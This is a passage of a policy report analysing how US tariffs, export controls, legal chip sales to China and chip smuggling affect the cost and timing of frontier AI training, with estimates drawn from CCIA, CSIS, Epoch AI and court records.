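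The 15.6% is reasonable if the full tariff is passed on to buyers, which CCIA assumes but does not measure. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a CSIS brief that CCIA paid for, offers a rough check. It finds that chips account for about 54 cents of every dollar spent on a data centre, so a 25% tariff on all of them would add around 13% to the cost. CSIS also says that the United States imports only 60% of its chips, which would lower the increase to 8%. However, CSIS's headline estimate, that a 100% tariff would add $1.44 trillion to a $2.7 trillion buildout, applies the tariff to every chip. Applying it to only 60% of their value would add about $0.86 trillion. For AI servers, CCIA's higher import share is more convincing, since more than 95% of US servers come from abroad.

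The evidence for the affected shares is much weaker. CCIA argues plausibly that a 15.6% rise in costs would use up most of the profit expected on a debt-financed project, but it doesn't base the 40% share on any observed response to a price rise. More than half of the total depends on that share. If the share were 20%, the annual cost would fall from $180 billion to $126 billion.

CCIA also counts a delayed project, a cancelled one and one that moves to Canada as the same loss. That may be defensible for US investment within a fixed period, but it is a poor measure of lost compute, because chips in Canada can still train models. The estimate treats each dollar of missing investment as about a dollar of lost output, but some of the workers, electricity and money would go to other uses, especially in a building boom that is already short of equipment.

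*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, estimates that a blanket 25% chip tariff would reduce US economic growth by 0.19% in its first year. CCIA estimates a loss of 0.56% of GDP a year from data centres alone. The two measures are not identical, but CCIA's figure looks high.

### How long a delay?

The delay formula converts each cost increase into a delay, assuming that sellers pass the full tariff on to buyers and that budgets stay fixed. The calculation uses two growth rates, 2.5× for a whole industry and 5× for the largest training runs.

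| Tariff | Added cost of a data centre | Delay at 2.5× yearly growth | Delay at 5× yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers (CCIA) | 15.6% | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 25% on chips, 60% of them imported (CSIS cost shares) | 8.0% | 1.0 month | 0.6 months |
| 10% on chips and servers (CCIA) | 6.2% | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 25% on chips, with servers exempt (CCIA) | 4.7% | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
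| 100% on all chips (CSIS) | 53.3% | 5.6 months | 3.2 months |

Even if CCIA is right that a fifth of planned capacity would disappear, the United States would be delayed by only about three months at 2.5× annual growth. Losing 10% of new capacity, CCIA's figure for the large cloud companies, would cause a delay of 1.4 months, while losing 40% would cause a delay of almost seven. OpenAI would be more exposed than Google because it relies heavily on debt-financed sites such as Stargate's, while Google can pay for data centres from its profits. Either company could shorten the delay by spending more, but smaller developers would find that harder.

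The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the government seems unlikely to tax every importer. Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies have promised to invest in American production. CSIS concludes that a tariff that exempted such companies would add very little to the cost of US data centres.

Developers in other countries would not pay a US import tariff. If the supply of chips were fixed, they might gain, as in the earlier example where buyers outside the United States got 17% more chips. Export controls would keep Chinese companies from buying those extra chips directly, but the tariff would still slow their American rivals. A broad US tariff is therefore counterproductive as a way to limit who can train frontier models, because it falls hardest on developers building in the United States.

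### Would data centres move abroad?

A developer could avoid the tariff by sending its servers straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Canada, the Nordic countries or the Gulf. Its engineers could still run the training from California, because the tariff does not apply to data. The company would still own the model, but the chips would be outside direct US jurisdiction.

Whether building abroad to avoid the tariff is worthwhile depends mainly on time. If the tariff is equivalent to a 1.9-month delay, a foreign site that comes online six months later is the worse choice unless its power or construction is much cheaper. A project that already has land, a grid connection and a partly finished building in Texas will almost certainly stay there. A project still choosing its site could move more easily, and the saving could be substantial, since 15.6% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre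 is $1.56 billion.

Companies may not have enough data centre capacity abroad to avoid a US tariff until late in the decade. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* totals the computing capacity of the AI clusters that companies had announced by mid-2025, excluding China. The United States would have about 87% of this capacity at the end of 2026 but only 54% by 2030. These figures cover a small part of the world's AI compute, and many announced projects will never open. Still, they suggest that a tariff imposed in 2027 would move few data centres abroad at first and could move considerably more of those planned for 2029 or 2030.

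A temporary tariff would push fewer data centres abroad than a permanent one, since a data centre takes years to build and a president can drop a tariff in a day. Uncertainty could have some effect even if no wider tariff is ever imposed. A company choosing a site now doesn't know whether its servers will be exempt when they reach the border, and it can reduce the risk of paying the tariff by putting part of its next expansion abroad.

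## Cost and access for smaller companies, universities and other countries

Most organisations could not train a frontier model even if no government taxed or restricted chips. They cannot afford a large enough chip cluster, and richer companies have already reserved much of the supply. Trade barriers matter only to developers that could otherwise afford the chips and find a seller.

### What a frontier model costs

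OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 2 kilowatts, the cluster needs about 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so this cluster would cost about $7.6 billion to build. Another Epoch AI estimate, $44 billion per gigawatt, gives $8.8 billion.

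The run itself costs much less, because it occupies the cluster for only about three months. Epoch AI spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment, adds the running costs and arrives at $8.5 billion a year for one gigawatt:

0.2 gigawatts × $8.5 billion × 90/365 ≈ $420 million

| Part of the cost | Share | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | 60% | $250 million |
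| Networking, buildings and other capital costs | 29% | $125 million |
| Electricity | 7% | $30 million |
| Other running costs | 4% | $15 million |

The estimated cost of the run is about $640 million if the chips stay useful for three years and about $350 million if they last seven. A developer that rents the chips also pays the cloud company's profit.

Experiments and failed attempts cost several times more than the training run itself. A $420 million run implies about $4.4 billion of research compute at the ratio Denain and Wu found for OpenAI, and $1.9 billion at MiniMax's ratio. MiniMax's lower ratio fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's ratio, which is close to OpenAI's, does not.

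Staff costs are harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI, they made up 15% of spending at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai in 2025, while staff and all other non-compute costs together made up 30% at Anthropic. In a study of four older models, including GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs and energy for only 2% to 6%.

Adding staff costs in the same proportion as MiniMax's brings the whole programme to about $2.5 billion. Using OpenAI's ratio for experiments and Anthropic's for everything else brings it to more than $7 billion. These rough totals are 6 to 18 times the cost of the final run.

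These costs are also rising quickly. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run on record cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, which works out to a doubling every year. The true rise may be steeper. The largest runs use five times as much compute each year, while the same money buys only 1.49 times as much, which implies that costs more than triple. Developers publish little about their newest models, so a chart of known costs could easily miss some of the increase. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute of all kinds in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

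A university that spent $25 million on 1,000 H100s would need more than 60 years to repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run, assuming 40% utilisation and 8-bit numbers. No change in trade policy would let academic researchers train a frontier model on a normal research budget, but they can still contribute to the field because many algorithmic advances need only a handful of chips.

Without trade barriers, the only possible frontier developers would therefore be today's leading American companies, Microsoft and Amazon, a few large Chinese technology companies, and perhaps some governments. Even in China, a lack of money could limit developers. Epoch AI finds that the country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

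### Who owns the chips and who gets the next ones

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of it in chips it designed itself. These estimates leave out smuggled chips (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), but too few chips are smuggled to change the shares much.

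Owning chips and training frontier models are different things. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025, for research and for serving users:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
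| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own data centres |

All five together probably used less than half of the world's compute. The GPT-6 Astra cluster has the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The world easily has enough chips for more frontier developers, but a newcomer has to get them from someone who plans to use them for something else.

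Most of the new supply goes to buyers who commit years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had promised to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute, under contracts that last up to 20 years. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. Cloud companies can borrow against such commitments to build data centres, but a startup with two years of funding can't make them.

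Companies can buy compute at short notice, but it is expensive. About $5 billion of Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter of 2026 came from short-term deals, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to the Chinese news brief *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026). Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI suspects this price includes a large premium.

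Even Anthropic's access to computing power is not entirely secure. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build AI products, and Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Access is less secure for smaller customers without multi-year contracts.

Nvidia has good reason to serve its largest and earliest customers first while memory and packaging limit how many chips it can ship. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that memory had risen from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63%. The largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that this would still not buy enough compute to meet demand.

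### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has tried only once to ration AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of China and a few other countries. The new rule required a licence by default to export advanced chips anywhere, because the bureau wanted to keep clusters large enough for frontier training where it thought theft, diversion and misuse were unlikely.

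It sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany. Companies with headquarters there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and there the existing restrictions stayed in place. Every other country was in the second tier and faced these limits:

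| Buyer in a second-tier country | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licences in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
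| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Validated companies had passed a security review by the US government, and their allocations did not count toward the country's cap. Companies from the first tier could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of their AI compute in the United States. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, because anyone who copies them does not need to repeat the training.

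The ordinary country cap of 50,000 H100s would have ruled out a frontier run in 2026, because a country using all of them would have needed about 15 months to match GPT-6 Astra. The allocations for validated companies were much looser. The bureau set them about one generation behind the cluster it expected the best models to need. Its forecast was fairly good, since the 270,000 H100s allowed at the end of 2026 slightly exceed the cluster on which OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra. A validated company could also have used its allocation in several countries at once, which would have been awkward for a single training run but fine for experiments and serving users.

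The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of US chip revenue, objected strongly that the government had written the rule without formally consulting companies. It also argued that identical caps for India and Luxembourg made no sense, and that a single large cloud company could fill a country's cap and shut out everyone else. Buyers would also have had a reason to apply early and ask for more than they needed. These are good objections to the design of the caps. Basing the caps on population or existing demand would have avoided the problem of identical caps, but not the others.

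The association also objected that allies such as Poland and Czechia were in the second tier. It counted more than twenty NATO members there, but the rule's list leaves 19 of the alliance's 32 members outside the first tier, so the rule still treats most of the alliance as a diversion risk.

The association's warning that buyers would turn to other suppliers is less convincing in the short run, since Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. The association was also wrong to suggest that the rule applied regardless of cluster size. The exception for small orders would have covered nearly every university, although buyers of newer chips would have reached its limit of 26.9 million TPP sooner, at only about 670 Blackwells.

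Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and partner countries, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster. The caps therefore never restrained the chip trade, and nobody knows how well they would have worked. For the next year and a half, companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied.

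The formal repeal on 19 November 2026 removed the control on model parameters and most of the licence exceptions. It kept an exception for chipmakers, and US rules still applied worldwide to chips produced abroad. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and added new ones for parts of Southeast Asia and for Brazil.

### A French developer and the Gulf states

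Mistral, a developer based in Paris, has never needed a US licence to buy AI chips in France. The controls of 2022 and 2023 did not cover France, and the AI Diffusion Rule put it in the least restricted tier. Export controls on chips therefore do not explain any gap in scale between Mistral's models and GPT-6 Astra.

Money explains who can train frontier models much better than tariffs or export controls do. A comparable cluster would cost $7.6 billion or more, and the research around it billions more. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Paying twice the American price for electricity would raise the total cost of a French data centre's compute by only about 7%. Finding a site with an available grid connection of more than 200 megawatts could be a bigger problem, because a year's wait costs a frontier developer far more than a high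 electricity bill.

A developer in Poland would also have reached the country cap, but only after spending about $1.25 billion on H100s. Few companies outside the United States and China could have spent that much. The greater risk for a small Polish company was that an American cloud provider would use up the cap first.

Licences matter much more in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have plenty of energy and sovereign wealth funds that could pay for a frontier cluster. Since October 2023, however, both have been in a group of countries for which the United States required licences for advanced chips, and the November 2026 measure restored that requirement. Washington can therefore decide whether a Gulf company gets 100,000 Blackwell chips, whatever the company offers to pay. This is the one case here in which an export control could clearly stop a developer that has the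 money.

A licence would not be enough for a Gulf developer to produce a frontier model, though. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI was renting, and was still trying to catch up. It offered top researchers enormous pay packages. A Gulf developer would have to compete for the same people, most of whom live elsewhere. War is another risk. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an April 2026 analysis which found that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

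The Gulf states can also host American companies' data centres. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, Google could have placed the equivalent of about 350,000 H100s in the Emirates, enough to train a frontier model. Google would still have decided who trained on them.

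## Chips that may be sold to China legally

China's largest technology companies have the money and many of the researchers needed to train frontier models, so export controls matter more for them than for almost anyone else. But in every year since 2022, Nvidia has had at least one AI chip it could legally ship to China. DeepSeek trained the models that alarmed Washington in early 2025 largely on those chips.

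### Designing a chip to fit under the limit

A chip just above a threshold needs a licence that the government will probably refuse. The best product for a restricted market is therefore a chip just below the threshold, which is almost as useful and needs no licence. The maker can produce one quickly by disabling part of an existing chip, and it only has to cut the specifications that the rule names.

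The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell a chip to China if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so the company made versions with slower links and almost no other changes. It announced the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023.

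| Chip | Processing (TPP) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Freely until October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | By licence from January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Freely until April 2025, then by licence |
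| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | By licence from January 2026 |

The A800 and H800 ran models nearly as well as the originals because their memory was just as fast. Training slowed more because the chips took longer to exchange results, but clever programming recovered much of the loss. DeepSeek reported setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication while training V3. Even if the slow links were the only reason for this, the loss was 15% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, which is equivalent to a delay of about two months under the delay formula.

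Gregory Allen of CSIS testified to Congress that former officials had told him the government understood the problem by December 2022. The government did not change the thresholds until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion. If all of that had been spent on H800s at $30,000 each, China would have received 300,000 H100e. The true number is lower because the total includes Nvidia's other products, such as graphics cards for games.

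The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, which made the H800 illegal to sell without a licence. It also added a test of performance density, meaning TPP per square millimetre of silicon, to stop companies from evading the limit with many small, fast chips. A large chip needed a licence if it had at least 2,400 TPP, and some chips with at least 1,600 TPP needed one if their density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had 2,368 TPP and a density of 2.9.

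The government did not regard every sale of less powerful chips to China as evasion of its export controls. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of this kind.

Neither test covered memory, so the H20 could have faster memory than the H100. Its links were as fast as the H100's, but it had only 15% of the arithmetic speed. Where arithmetic is the bottleneck, as in most training, a developer needs almost seven H20s to replace one H100. Inference depends more on memory speed. If a model's parameters fill 60 gigabytes, an H100 serving a single user can produce at most 56 pieces of text a second, and an H20 at most 67. The H20 loses this advantage when it has to read a very long prompt or serve many users at once, because both take more arithmetic.

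Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. At $12,000 a chip, that is around 1.5 million H20s. Despite their low computing power, the chips were of some use for training, because reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference.

In April 2025 the US government also required a licence for the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, the government cited the chip's memory and interconnect speeds, which Nvidia had not cut, and its possible use in supercomputers. NVIDIA (2026) lists a $4.5 billion charge for the H20 in that quarter. Nvidia then offered China the RTX 6000D, whose memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s was just under a new limit of 1,400 GB/s. The chip had slow memory as well as limited computing power, and few customers bought it.

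The Commerce Department reversed itself in July 2025 and said it would license the H20. But Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Nvidia had H20 sales of about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. That is roughly 4,000 chips, so the statement in *Ball game's over* that Nvidia never sold any after the reversal is slightly too strong. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

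### Buying ahead of a ban

Export controls don't take away chips that a developer already has, so a buyer that expects a ban has good reason to order early, even if some of the chips sit idle for a while.

Suppose a company plans to buy 1 unit of compute this year, 2.5 units next year and 6.25 the year after. It expects a ban at the end of this year, so it buys next year's chips now. At the end of next year it has 3.5 units, the same as it would have had without the ban. It falls behind only in the third year, when it still has 3.5 units instead of 9.75, which puts it about 13 months behind its plan. To postpone the ban's effect by another year, the company would have to spend almost ten times its original budget in the first year, and its chips would be ageing by the third.

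Chinese companies also stocked up on the H20 before it was banned. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had expected a restriction since 2024, according to Zafar's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA’s H20*, which relays a Nikkei report. Orders exceeded $12 billion, and Nvidia delivered billions of dollars' worth before the ban in April 2025. The full $12 billion would have bought a million H20s, two thirds of the number Epoch AI estimates China imported, but the ban blocked an unknown share of the orders.

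DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, points out that DeepSeek used mostly H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had sold legally. The H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months. Many people took the models as proof that export controls had failed. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 thresholds were badly chosen, but we can't infer much from it about what a Chinese developer could do without a supply of such chips. If a leading chip stays useful for frontier training for about four years, H800s from 2023 could still matter in 2027.

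### The rule of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls, replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The most powerful chips that qualify are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and the Institute for Progress notes that it exceeds the older thresholds almost tenfold.

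This time the government set the limits to fit existing chips, and two conditions discourage companies from designing new ones to meet them. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the total performance shipped to China must not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped of the same chip to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so the second condition would not allow any to be shipped.

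The volume limit is loose for the H200, however, because it counts American sales since the chip's launch, which came long before many buyers moved on to Blackwell. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimates that the limit would allow about 900,000 chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that legal imports and Chinese factories had together supplied about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Sales up to the limit would have raised that total by three quarters.

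Every shipment must also pass through an independent laboratory in the United States, so the 25% import duty applies to it. The laboratory tests a sample of the chips and checks that their speed, memory and links match the application. This can catch mislabelled chips, but it can't show where the chips end up after they are exported.

The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the security of the data centre, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries. A customer that rents out the chips needs the bureau's permission to share the parameters of models trained on them with users not listed in the application. None of these conditions prohibits a civilian company from training a frontier model, so an approved Chinese developer with 100,000 H200s could legally use all of them for a single training run.

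The looser policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, the bureau would still presume denial.

### What reached China in 2026

By May the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Members of Congress who wanted a stricter policy objected to the licences, and Senate bills would let Congress review them (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

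Chinese approval has been harder to get than American approval. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they might be allowed to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors for inference where possible. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Reuters article says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by early November, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

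Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In August it had forecast no such revenue. The sales made up 2.2% of its $107.6 billion data centre revenue for the quarter. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, they amount to 60,000 to 96,000 H200s, which fits the reports of 10,000 for each of several companies.

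The Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips is harder to reconcile with these accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion, and US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping them there should have required licences. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or the two unnamed people who gave the figure may be wrong. Counting only the chips that Nvidia reported selling is safer.

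A company with 10,000 H200s would need about six years to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run, at 40% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers. If Beijing released the whole stockpile to one developer, the run could take about 38 days. Chinese frontier training therefore depends far more on whether the stockpile is real and stays in Hong Kong than on the licensed deliveries so far.

Further deliveries look unlikely for now. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had none in its forecast. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to open the market, had resigned as chief executive a week earlier. Nvidia also has better uses for its share of TSMC's production capacity.

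Demand was clearly strong. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At triple the price, a developer with a fixed budget can buy only a third as many servers, which is equivalent to a delay of about 14 months if compute grows 2.5× a year.

Chinese companies have also resumed buying chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese orders totalled more than 6 million, but Nvidia may be able to make only 3 million worldwide in 2027. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had requested.

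For the three companies, that would mean at least 150,000 to 300,000 cards. If the card stays below 4,800 TPP, each is worth at most 0.3 H100e, so 300,000 cards would add at most 90,000 H100e. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies want the cards mainly for inference. Commercial deliveries should begin in early 2027.

### The argument over selling

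Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. Programmers who write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, find it hard to switch to another maker's chips, and Huawei might otherwise have made the sales that Nvidia makes in China. The sales also pay for Nvidia's research. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and argued that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

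Opponents of these sales answer that the chips would directly increase what Chinese developers can train. The Council on Foreign Relations says that the H200 is far more powerful than any other chip American companies sell to China. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues also doubt that sales would hold Huawei back. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in any case, and Beijing can reserve part of the market for Chinese chips by restricting imports.

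Beijing has since restricted purchases of Nvidia's H20 and then its H200. American sales can't take customers from Huawei if the Chinese government decides how many American chips its companies may buy. Nvidia also didn't need the revenue. Its data centre business more than doubled in a year when China contributed very little.

Supporters are right that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects that for at least the next few years developers will choose Western chips for training where they can get them. But the orders for 6 million workstation cards show that developers still prefer Nvidia after more than a year of very low legal sales. Continued sales of the most powerful permitted chips therefore don't seem necessary to preserve this preference, at least in the short run.

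A fairer objection is that nobody has tested a steady policy. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July and made a much better chip eligible for export six months later. These reversals would have given Chinese officials good reason to distrust American supply. Reliable sales might have made China more dependent on American chips. But China wanted to rely less on American technology anyway, and one administration's promise of steady supply would not bind the next.

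The opponents' fears have not come true on a large scale either. Fewer than 100,000 H200s appear to have reached Chinese companies through reported licensed sales, compared with the 900,000 that the American limit might have allowed. But China's restraint kept the number down more than the American rule did, and Beijing could change its mind about any chips it can still obtain.

Beijing wants companies to use American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese chips for inference. This makes the H200 a particularly poor chip to sell to China, because each one adds to frontier training and takes little business from Huawei. A slower card such as the RTX PRO 5500 adds much less to what a developer can train, and it competes with Chinese chips for inference.

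## Smuggling and transshipment

Many of the Nvidia chips in China arrived without a licence. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, several times the compute supplied by Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in 2026. The true figure could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that estimate.

### From a legal sale to a Chinese buyer

In most of the large known cases, the first sale of the chips looked legal. A company outside China orders servers and says they are for its own data centre. Intermediaries then send some or all of them to China, where brokers resell them. This is diversion, because a legally sold product reaches a user or place that the rules forbid. If the goods pass through a third country on the way, it is also transshipment.

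The original purchase and final resale of smuggled chips can both look like ordinary business. Until November 2026, companies in Malaysia and Singapore could generally buy advanced chips without a US licence, and new cloud companies everywhere were ordering them by the thousand. Selling restricted chips within China is not illegal there. The violation happens when the servers leave the country where they were bought, usually far from any US official.

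Chinese sellers have little need to hide. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found almost 100 shops, that claimed to sell restricted chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counted 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable, and brokers have an incentive to advertise chips they haven't yet found.

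Public records show only small quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about half a year. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that the buyers included universities on a US blacklist. A few dozen chips are useful for academic or military research but irrelevant to frontier training, so the large cases matter much more for this report.

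### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, two of the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and brokers forwarded many of them to customers in China. Prosecutors say the group used false documents to satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff and showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas in place of the servers that had already left.

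The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say in the indictment that most of them ended up in China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, and assumes that between half and all of it was diverted. At the same ratio, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e.

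According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), one of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Prosecutors describe him as a broker and fixer. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

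Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or whether the other two men are guilty.

The amount affects how long a frontier training run would take. At 40% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, a developer with 141,000 H100e in one cluster could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in about five and a half months, but would need more than two years with 29,000 H100e. However, the servers went to customers through several brokers, and nobody has shown that any one developer received most of them.

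### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023, soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it counted hardware equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. Most of them seem to have been Blackwells, so they would amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents.

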